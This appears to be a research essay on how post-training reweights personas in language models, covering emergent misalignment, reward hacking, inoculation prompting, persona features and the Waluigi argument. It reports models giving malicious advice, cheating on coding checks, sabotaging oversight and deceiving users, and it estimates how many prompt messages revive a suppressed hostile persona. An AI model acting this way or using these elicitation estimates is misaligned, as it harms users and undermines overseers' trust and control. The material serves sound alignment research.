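*The persona selection model* cites two possible examples of learning something more basic. Guo and colleagues (2025) studied unfamiliar ciphers, and Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied small models that appear to learn chess puzzles from scratch. What these results imply about reweighting depends on the training method. The tilting formula doesn't limit what supervised fine-tuning can teach, so results from that method would show only that post-training as a whole can teach new skills. Only a result from reward training on the model's own answers could show that reward alone can teach them.

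### Reaching a rare skill one step at a time

A skill can be too rare to observe in the base model and still be learnable over several rounds of training. Suppose the skill has two steps. The base model completes the first step in one of every 1,000 attempts, and the second in one of every 1,000 attempts that complete the first. It therefore completes both about once in a million attempts. If we draw 3,000 answers, there is a 0.3% chance that any of them is complete, so training that rewards only complete answers will probably have nothing to reinforce.

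But the same 3,000 answers have a 95% chance of including the first step, so we can reward that step first, draw new answers from the trained model, and then reward only complete solutions. The table assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum at β = 0.1, with the current model as the reference.

| Model | Neither step | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
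| After rewarding the first step | 4.3% | 95.6% | 0.1% |
| After rewarding both steps | 0.2% | 4.3% | 95.5% |

After the first round, the complete skill appears about once in 1,000 attempts, so another 3,000 answers will probably include it. The two rounds need roughly 6,000 answers, while the base model would need about three million to produce one complete success. With five such steps, five rounds would need about 15,000 answers, compared with about three million billion from the base model alone.

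None of this violates the support theorem. The rewards of the two rounds add up, as they do whenever developers reset the reference, so the result is still a single tilt of the base model. If r₁ is the reward for the first step and r₂ is the reward for completing both, the final model is

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y)) / β )

If the second step had a probability of exactly zero after the first, no number of rounds would produce it. Fresh sampling doesn't change what the base model could produce in principle, but it lets training find successes that were too rare to sample at the start.

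Intermediate rewards can come from several sources. Manufactoria's test cases gave partial credit. Yuan and colleagues used pairs of functions as a step towards longer chains, relying on shared weights to transfer the skill. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeatedly choosing new training problems that the current model fails with one attempt but solves when given many, so that the problems get harder as the model improves.

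Someone still has to choose these rewards, and a bad choice can lead training away from the goal. Suppose another first step also passes some of the tests but leads to a dead end. Rewarding it equally would make it common and leave fewer attempts that could reach the complete solution.

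## Does alignment training select a persona the base model already had?

A model can gain new skills from reward training while still playing a character it could have played before that training. Someone can therefore accept that reward training builds skills and still hold that the assistant's character came from pretraining.

### From simulators to a selected assistant

The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a base model has no goals and works more like a set of physical laws for text. It produces plausible continuations of an opening, and anything with goals is a character in those continuations. The same network can continue a saint's letter and a murderer's confession, so neither character's goals belong to the network.

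Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds took a similar view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one, because resampling its final answer can produce a different object that also fits its earlier replies. Likewise, many characters can fit the start of a conversation, and each further sentence rules some out.

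In simulator theory, characters are short-lived. But the philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that developers design an assistant as one stable character. The "evil" character that researchers have found in some badly trained models also recurs without being prompted. *The persona selection model* extends the theory to these lasting characters. In this view, post-training elicits one character, the Assistant, and refines its traits. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the example's answer to its prompt.

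The best argument that alignment training selects an existing persona is that reusing one changes the model less than building a separate source of goal-directed behavior. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which the assistant says things a knowledgeable, decent person might say. The base model can already simulate such people, including their plans and goals, so adapting that ability is enough to fit the data. Neural network training probably favors such reuse. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates. The comparison supports a weaker claim than selection, namely that training reuses an existing persona and modifies it.

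Some behavior is hard to explain unless alignment training selects a persona the base model already had. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Nothing in Claude's post-training plausibly rewards an interest in paperclips, but stories about AI takeover often feature them.

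### What a tilt does to a mixture of personas

Suppose the base model is a mixture of personas. Persona k has weight w_k and gives answer y with probability p_k(y|x):

π₀(y|x) = Σ w_k · p_k(y|x), summed over all personas k

Let Z_k be persona k's average of exp(r/β). Multiplying the whole mixture by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives another mixture, with

new weight of persona k = w_k · Z_k / Z

new answers of persona k = p_k(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z_k

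The first formula describes selection, since personas that earn more reward gain weight. The second tilts each persona's own answers towards reward.

Suppose a helpful persona has 95% of the weight and always answers a question correctly. A hostile persona has the other 5% and answers correctly 20% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2.

| | Helpful, before | Helpful, after | Hostile, before | Hostile, after |
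|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 95% | 98.9% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% | 20% | 97% |

Wrong answers fall from 4% of the total to about 0.03%. Giving the hostile persona less weight reduces wrong answers by a factor of about 5, and changing how that persona answers reduces them by a further factor of about 30. In this example, the tilt works mostly by changing how the hostile persona answers.

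If a process could change only the personas' weights, not their answers, and faced the same penalty of β per nat, the optimal hostile weight would be 0.1%, about a tenth of what the tilt leaves. The tilt leaves more because it can keep the hostile persona's correct answers and discard the wrong ones. Lowering β barely reduces the hostile weight under the tilt, which never falls below 1.04%. A hostile persona that always answered correctly in training would keep its full 5%.

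However, the same base model can also be divided into personas in other ways. It could contain one persona that is right 96% of the time, or two personas, one always right and the other, with a weight of 4%, always wrong. The tilt only changes answers if there is a single persona, and only selects between personas if there are these two. All three descriptions give the same probabilities before and after training, so we can't tell which is correct from answers to one question. *R²A* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to adopt personas, also separates the selection of a persona from its "realization" in behavior. It calls this a functional decomposition and does not require the network to have separate parts for the two.

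Asking several questions in one conversation can help show whether wrong answers come from a hostile persona or from a single persona that makes independent errors. If the hostile persona persists throughout the conversation, the base model gets two such questions wrong 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.16% for a single persona with independent errors. A persona is a useful explanation when it accounts for patterns like this across situations.

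The tilting formula applies to each prompt separately. Under the persona selection view, the model instead uses one distribution over characters for many prompts, so evidence from coding prompts also changes the character that answers all the others.

### From bad code to bad character

Betley and colleagues published the best-known evidence for such a shared character in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

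Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the effect and found that it also occurs after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset contained 6,000 examples. They tested the models on 44 prompts, including one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested ideas such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice.

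Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which the tilting formula doesn't cover. But Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers or insecure code. This also caused emergent misalignment, more so in a version without safety training. Before this training, o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning. Afterward, it sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona or a named character such as "AntiGPT". The reward is just a number and doesn't describe a persona, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have drawn on a representation already in the model.

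Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a faulty check, is a more realistic route to misalignment than an artificial grader that rewards bad advice. Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated this in a simple open-source environment, averaging four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect. Their model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight.

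Under the persona selection view, all this is an inference about character that resembles a Bayesian update, with each training answer as evidence. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Persona | Initial weight | Chance of writing insecure code | Weight after 1 example | Weight after 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98.9% | 1% | 73% | <0.01% |
| Careless | 1% | 30% | 22% | 1% |
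| Malicious | 0.1% | 60% | 4% | 99% |

One objection is that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or untrained, not malicious. If we swap the 30% and 60% in the table, the weight on the malicious persona after ten examples is about 0.01%, and the theory predicts a careless but well-meaning assistant. Nobody measured these probabilities beforehand. The security-course control gives the theory some support by showing that the apparent reason for writing the code matters, but it doesn't measure the probabilities either.

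A model trained on archaic bird names gives a clearer test. It wrote as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and even claimed that the United States had 38 states. A nineteenth-century writer is much more likely than a modern one to use such names, so it is hard to see how the theory could have predicted a modern persona instead.

The size of the effect also fits poorly with literal Bayesian updating. After 6,000 examples, nearly all the weight should rest on whichever persona best predicts the code. Yet Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which fluent, emergently misaligned models gave misaligned answers only about 40% of the time. The theory could allow for this, since a malicious persona could answer many questions harmlessly and a training step need not count as a full, independent piece of evidence. But these allowances make the theory better at predicting the direction of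 a change than its size.

### Changing what an answer implies

If training on bad answers affects a model because of what they imply about the character giving them, changing that implication should change the result. Inoculation prompting changes it by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then removing the instruction for testing. In the invented example, suppose the user explicitly asks for insecure code, and the honest persona writes it 60% of the time, as often as the malicious one. The insecure code then no longer favors the malicious persona.

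*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Training on the modified data produced far less misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the added sentence.

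The content of the instruction mattered. A sentence describing the subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that left them out did not. *Shallow Beliefs* found that inoculation prompting also reduced misalignment from reward hacking, so the method works with reinforcement learning too.

The persona selection view doesn't easily explain the result from one of the three datasets. This dataset contained only unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on it still caused some misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats such answers as a sign of malign intent, since the "evil assistant" instruction reduced the effect. That is possible, but few people would have predicted it from the idea that training makes the assistant more like someone who would give these answers.

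Tan and colleagues also propose an explanation that doesn't require characters. If an instruction already makes a trait likely, training has less to change. In the simplest model of training, each answer has one score, and training raises the score of a copied answer in proportion to one minus its probability. If an instruction raises that probability from 1% to 90%, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.10. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the resulting model answered in English but often still used capitals. Inoculation can therefore separate two habits without changing what the answers imply about anyone's motives.

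Another experiment supports the idea that the instruction has to make the trait expected. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to associate one invented name with capital letters and another with Spanish. Instructions that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it. The result fits both explanations, because an expected answer is weak evidence about character and also causes a small update.

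Inoculation may also make the misbehavior depend on context instead of preventing it. Inoculated models still gave broadly misaligned answers when the test prompt included "You write insecure code", although that prompt contained no instruction to be malicious and had not appeared in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can leave misalignment that particular contexts still trigger.

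The persona selection view also predicts that training a model on statements about an assistant can change the assistant's behavior, since these statements too are evidence about its character. *The persona selection model* cites an experiment in which a model was trained on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had not been trained on any such answers.

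In *Shallow Beliefs*, researchers trained a model on synthetic documents meant to stop reward hacking from leading to misalignment. Behavioral tests suggested that the model believed the documents, but reward hacking still made it misaligned. In a control experiment, documents that taught a new association, rather than contradicting an existing one, did steer the results of reinforcement learning. A model can therefore pass tests for a belief that has little influence on how later training changes its character.

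### Personas inside the network

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for directions in these activations that correspond to traits, then add one of those directions to the activations to see whether the network's behavior changes.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, on GPT-4o's activations for a sample of its pretraining text. They compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after harmful fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most and narrowed these to the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment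 in the fine-tuned models.

It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the standard test detected any misalignment. But several of the other features concern sarcasm, and each dataset produced its own pattern of misbehavior, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. This looks more like a blend of tendencies than the selection of one malicious persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of persona features in four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment as high as 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent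 misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction–response pairs based on the same content did. The persona selection view can accommodate this result, because a story about a villain is little evidence about the assistant. The result also means that finding a villain in the pretraining text isn't enough to predict that training will bring out that persona.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced that to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4%. This is strong causal evidence that harmful training uses something already in the model. But the original model had already been through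 post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions came from pretraining.

Chen and colleagues (2025) studied "persona vectors", directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to *The persona selection model*, prompts and training data can both shift a model along these vectors. This supports comparing fine-tuning to conditioning, since a prompt changes the character without changing any weights.

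*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with base models. Three open models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered the same 240 questions in each. Each role's vector is the average of a model's activations while playing that role. Across models, these vectors varied mainly along a line from fantastical characters to professional ones, with the default assistant close to the professional end. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors.

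Lu and colleagues then took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to the corresponding base models. When asked to continue "My job is to", the base models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. The base models therefore already had a direction for helpful people, which seems to have acquired further associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. (The experiment shows where this direction leads in a base model, but not how often the base model would produce such a character on its own.)

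A model can still move along the axis after post-training. Conversations about coding kept the models close to the assistant end, but emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI made them drift away. To counter this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value along the axis and raised any activation that fell below it. In two models, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, with almost no loss on four ability tests.

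Distance from the assistant doesn't determine how a character behaves, though. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. The persona directions also explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. Simple classifiers could read emotional content from base models' activations as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned models. The paper presents this as direct support for the persona selection view, but recognizing an emotion in a text is different from having a character that acts on it. Marks and colleagues also caution that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers who study model internals to overestimate how much training reuses.

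### Changing the characters in the pretraining text

If alignment training draws on characters from pretraining, different pretraining text should produce a different assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most text about AI from one model's training data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each of the 4,174 test questions offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often each base model, prompted to act as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned action.

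| Pretraining text | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to questions they did not cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. After post-training, adding documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The characters available to post-training therefore don't have to build up over the whole of pretraining.

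Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO preference training, without reinforcement learning. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

But the model trained on text about misaligned AI, which was the worst before post-training, ended up better than the ordinary one. An exact tilt would multiply both models' odds of the misaligned action on a given question by the same factor, so it could not reverse their order on that question. Supervised training and DPO don't have to follow that formula, so the reversal doesn't contradict it. But the reversal does show that the assistant's character doesn't depend only on the base model's tendencies. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behavior may make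 the behavior easier for post-training to target.

Good examples in pretraining also failed to protect against emergent misalignment. This is unsurprising in the invented Bayesian example, where one insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious persona over the honest one by 60. Making the malicious persona ten times rarer at the start would delay the change by less than one example.

Each pretraining condition had only one run, and the test used simple two-way choices, so small differences may not be reliable. But the fall from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss for those reasons, and it is good evidence that pretraining text influences the assistant's character. It doesn't show how much of that influence would survive extensive reinforcement learning.

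### Does the selected persona stay intact?

The mixture formula implies that training can change a persona as well as select it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) later measured how assigning a persona changed a model's answers at different stages of training. Training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. In the models with the clearest results, separate adjustments for each attribute and task predicted answers to new questions better than one overall adjustment. Most effects kept their direction, which is more consistent with training that refines existing personas than with training that replaces them.

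*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to simulate characters in general, in addition to shifting weight from the assistant to darker characters. To test this, the researchers had models answer questionnaires while playing various roles. They compared models given harmful fine-tuning with models given harmless fine-tuning and with the original models, and also checked for a general loss of ability. If this damage contributes to emergent misalignment, a harmful answer may come from a model simulating the assistant badly rather than successfully simulating a villain.

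*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) identifies a related gap in the persona selection view, which doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be or whether it will explain all of the model's behavior. Without such predictions, almost any mixture of good and bad answers could count as a persona.

### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the Assistant persona explains. They consider it too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions the base model, partly because of the coin-flip test. They also describe a range of possible answers to whether all goal-directed behavior in an AI assistant comes from the persona.

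The "shoggoth" view, at one extreme, is named after a fictional monster that internet drawings show wearing a friendly mask. It holds that the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them, so understanding the Assistant would not help much in predicting the network's behavior in unfamiliar situations. The "operating system" view, at the other extreme, holds that the network is a neutral simulator that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own, so making the Assistant safe would be most of the work of making the model safe.

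The "router" view lies between these. It holds that each answer comes from some persona, but that post-training has added a mechanism that chooses which persona appears. A router trained to keep users engaged could switch between personas until one held the user's attention, even if no persona had that aim.

Marks and colleagues use deception to illustrate the router. Suppose a base model can simulate one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies. It could also learn to switch to the less informed character whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the system would deceive the user even though neither character is lying.

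An exact tilt can produce this switch without any new mechanism, because the new persona weights depend on the prompt. Suppose the less informed persona starts with a weight of 1%, β is 0.1, and only the persona whose answer the developers want earns a reward of 1. The less informed persona's weight then rises to 99.6% on questions about the Olympics and falls below one in a million on questions about other recent events. Reweighting existing personas can therefore make the whole system pursue an aim that none of them has.

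Goal-directed behavior can also develop without a persona, as it did when AlphaZero learned Go from random weights. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will create more opportunities for this, especially on tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running equipment across hundreds of factories. They did not find the persona selection view noticeably less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition and have no measurement to support it.

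## Do suppressed personas survive alignment training?

Alignment training can make an unwanted persona rare without removing it from the model. A latent antagonist is a persona with unwanted aims that remains available after the training. How much it matters depends on how far training lowers its weight and what it takes to raise that weight again.

The exact optimum scales each persona's weight by its average of exp(r/β). This average is never zero when rewards are finite, so no persona disappears entirely. At β = 0.1 and a reward range of 1, a persona that starts at 1% keeps a weight of at least one in 2.2 million.

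That is the worst case for the antagonist, where it gets the lowest reward every time. An antagonist that behaves well in training keeps far more of its weight. Suppose the base model mixes three personas, a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and β is 0.1.

| Persona | Right answers in training | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100% | 90% | 94.2% |
| Careless | 50% | 9% | 4.7% |
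| Antagonist | 100% | 1% | 1.05% |

The antagonist gains slightly because the careless persona loses weight, but its odds against the good persona stay at exactly 1 to 90. Lowering β or adding rounds of training doesn't change those odds, provided the two personas get the same reward on every training prompt. An equal average reward isn't enough, because averaging exp(r/β) favors the persona whose rewards vary more. Although the rewards don't distinguish between the two personas, shared parameters in a real network could move the odds in either direction.

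### The Waluigi argument

In 2023, Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo called the good character Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after a Nintendo hero and his rival. In Nardo's example, a prompt insists that a chatbot hates croissants. Someone who read about this character in a novel might suspect that it secretly loves croissants and is only pretending to hate them. A model that predicts text well should also give that possibility some probability, so describing the croissant hater also makes the pretender more likely.

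Nardo explains the effect in several ways. Rules tend to appear near examples of people breaking them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there discuss pink elephants. Stories that introduce a hero usually go on to introduce a villain with the hero's traits reversed. Finally, once a character has been described, its opposite takes little extra information to describe, because most of the description specifies which traits matter and very little specifies which way each one points. If identifying each of ten traits takes 10 bits and giving its direction takes 1, the good character takes 110 bits to describe, and its opposite takes at most 10 more.

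But a short description doesn't make a character probable. Nardo concedes that description length is probably the wrong measure and suggests using −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the character. On that measure, calling Waluigi simple once Luigi is specified just means that the model gives Waluigi a high probability, which is the claim that needs evidence.

### Do conversations get stuck?

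Nardo also conjectured that conversations drift towards the bad character and stay there. A polite reply is consistent with both characters, because a bad character can imitate a good one, but a single hostile reply rules out the good character, which would not act badly. Nardo's evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in published conversations from early 2023 turned from polite to rude but never back.

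Commenters showed that this argument fails for an ideal predictor. Suppose Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each character starts with a probability of 50%. Each A doubles the odds of Luigi, so after ten A's the probability of Waluigi is 1 in 1,025. The probability that a B has appeared is 25% after one message and approaches 50% as the conversation continues, but never exceeds it. Sampling one message at a time from an ideal predictor gives the same distribution of conversations as choosing a character at the start and keeping it. Nardo accepted the correction.

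The conjecture partly holds if the model has a limited memory. If the model sees only the last ten messages, Waluigi's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, and a B appears about once in 2,050 messages. If Waluigi writes only B once exposed, the model will eventually switch to Waluigi permanently. With a memory of 100 messages, though, the expected wait rises to more than 10³⁰ messages. The conjecture is also more plausible if Waluigi writes B only 1% of the time. After 100 polite messages, its probability has fallen only from 50% to 27%, and the next message has about a 1 in 370 chance of being a B.

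The asymmetry is also weaker than Nardo assumed. Fiction has plenty of undercover agents and gruff heroes, so hostile words don't rule out a good character. One commenter got a harmful reply from ChatGPT, but it went back to being a well-behaved assistant when asked for more. Another expected the problem to mostly disappear once models were trained on many conversations in which an assistant recovers from small lapses.

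### Does training strengthen the antagonist?

Nardo went further and called RLHF an irreparably inadequate solution to alignment, arguing that it leaves deceptive characters in place and may make them worse. The claim that they remain is consistent with the tilt, since an antagonist that earns full reward keeps its odds. One commenter called this the weakest section of Nardo's argument, and there is little evidence that RLHF makes these characters worse. Nardo cited tests by Perez and colleagues in which more RLHF made models more likely to make certain worrying statements, but that doesn't show that a hidden character became more likely.

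When asked for a mechanism, Nardo compared training to killing off badly behaved characters one by one until the survivors learn to deceive. A commenter replied that there is no such population. The network has a single probability distribution over what it is, perhaps 99% Luigi and 1% Waluigi, and each training step adjusts it slightly. On this account, no character survives to learn from the removal of the others. But adjusting one distribution can have the same result as reweighting a population, so the objection doesn't show that Waluigi's share must shrink.

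Another commenter pointed out that a character that never appears in training can't gain from the reward it would have earned. If it appears but writes exactly what the good character would write, the reward strengthens both alike. Training can favor the antagonist only if some difference between the two works to its advantage.

A third reader suggested that a network's good behavior might depend on an internal quantity that happens to be positive on every training prompt. Training would then never test what happens when the quantity is negative. In a small experiment, an agent that had learned to balance a pole failed when an extra input moved far from its training value. But as another reader noted, a network that fails in unfamiliar conditions isn't necessarily pursuing the opposite of its goal.

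Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theorem in Nardo's favor. They don't treat the model as a mixture, which adds up the personas' probabilities. They multiply those probabilities together, each raised to a weight, so that every component influences every output:

P(y) ∝ P₁(y)^w₁ · P₂(y)^w₂ · … , with weights that add up to one

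Raising Luigi's weight shifts the model's log-probabilities in Luigi's direction. If the model must stay close to its old behavior, something else has to offset that shift. Suppose each unit of Luigi's weight shifts the log-probabilities by 1, and each unit of Waluigi's shifts them by 0.5 in the opposite direction. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and the net shift may not exceed 0.02, a rise of 0.16 in Waluigi's weight can offset the other 0.08.

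This conclusion depends heavily on the requirement that behavior barely change. If behavior may change by 0.10, nothing has to offset the effect of Luigi's gain in weight, and alignment training is supposed to change behavior. Lowering the weight of another helpful component would also offset that effect. The theorem's simplest case rules this out by assuming that no component other than Waluigi loses weight. But that case can't occur, because the weights add up to one, so Luigi and Waluigi can't both gain unless another component loses weight. Allowing components that are neutral towards Luigi to lose weight fixes this problem. Lee, Kondor and Ngo call the analysis a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have identified such components in a trained model.

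They also prove that, for the same small divergence, bringing out the antagonist and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than only reinforcing the good persona. This is at least consistent with Tice and colleagues' finding that a model pretrained on stories of misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model.

### How context restores a suppressed persona

A persona with little weight can return if the conversation keeps supplying evidence for it. Under Bayes' rule, each message multiplies the odds of the antagonist by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message is under the antagonist than under the good persona. If the odds start at 1 to 999 and each message is three times as probable under the antagonist, the antagonist becomes more probable than the good persona after seven messages, or after thirteen if the odds start at one in a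 million.

| Antagonist's starting weight | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 messages | 7 messages | 3 messages |
| 1 in a million | 35 messages | 13 messages | 6 messages |
| 1 in a billion | 52 messages | 19 messages | 9 messages |

If each message favors the antagonist by a likelihood ratio of 3, only about six more messages are needed to offset making it a thousand times rarer. At β = 0.1 and a reward range of 1, the tilt can lower the antagonist's log-odds by at most 10 nats, which nine or ten such messages would offset.

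The calculation assumes that the persona weights learned in training carry over unchanged to the new conversation. If training also covered conversations like this one, it could suppress the antagonist again there. The calculation also assumes that the messages distinguish the two characters. An antagonist that imitates the good persona perfectly has a ratio of 1 on ordinary messages, so ordinary training doesn't remove it and ordinary conversation doesn't bring it out.

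Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a more general version. They write the model as a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α, and score behavior from −1 to 1. The bad component must have an average score of γ or lower after any prompt, where γ is negative. In text that it writes, each new sentence must also supply, on average, more than d nats of evidence for it over the good component. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

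( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ) / d

If α is one in a million, ε is 0.1 and the ratio is 3 per sentence, this gives about 16 sentences. Reaching even odds takes 13, but the theorem requires the bad component to take over almost completely.

The proof extends to common safeguards. Choosing the best-behaved of n answers adds log(n)/d sentences to the prompt needed to elicit bad behavior, or about six for a thousand answers in the same example. A fixed instruction to behave well adds a number of sentences proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own replies count as evidence for the good component. If each user message multiplies the antagonist's odds by 3 and each refusal halves them, each exchange multiplies them by 1.5. Starting from 1 to 999, it then takes 18 exchanges instead of seven for the odds to pass even. If each refusal divides the odds by 3 or more, the antagonist's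 odds never rise above where they started.

A real model's components aren't labeled, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express a disagreeable personality and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. When they filled the original chat model's context with text from this copy, the model's behavior changed after about three sentences, close to what their fitted curve predicted. Across the Llama models and behaviors they studied, they estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 nats, or weights between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. Each sentence supplied 5 to 20 nats, far more than the 1.1 nats from a ratio of 3. These estimates are rough because the stand-in may differ a good deal from anything inside the original model.

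Wolf and colleagues also found d to be about five times smaller for a pretrained model than for the RLHF model. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but easier to tell apart from the model's normal behavior. Suppose training cut α from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million but raised d from 4 to 20. Reaching even odds would then take about 0.9 sentences instead of 1.2. The difference in d is the closest thing to measured support for Nardo's claim that training makes the opposite easier to elicit. A simpler reading is that the pretrained model had no firm good character, so its ordinary text was closer to the bad stand-in's.

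### How closely models follow the odds

The simple calculation treats every message as new evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested how evidence accumulates in real models. It used five personas that have a low probability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. For each persona, the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The prompt included up to 128 earlier questions, answered as the persona would.

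The probability of answering in character rose slowly, then steeply, then leveled off, as Bayes' rule predicts. But later examples counted for less than earlier ones, with the log-odds growing as the number of examples raised to a power below 1. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of messages, the antagonist with starting odds of 1 to 999 would need 40 messages instead of seven, and the one at one in a million would need 159 instead of thirteen. Strong suppression would then protect the model considerably better than the simple calculation suggests.

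Steering the model's activations towards the persona added a roughly fixed amount to the log-odds, which shifted the whole curve. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. However, the test used yes-or-no statements about the self, and a model that says it would manipulate people may not do so when given a task.

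### Bypassed or removed?

An early experiment found that a network still stored unwanted behavior after training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They located vectors in its weights that make insults and obscenities more likely, then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

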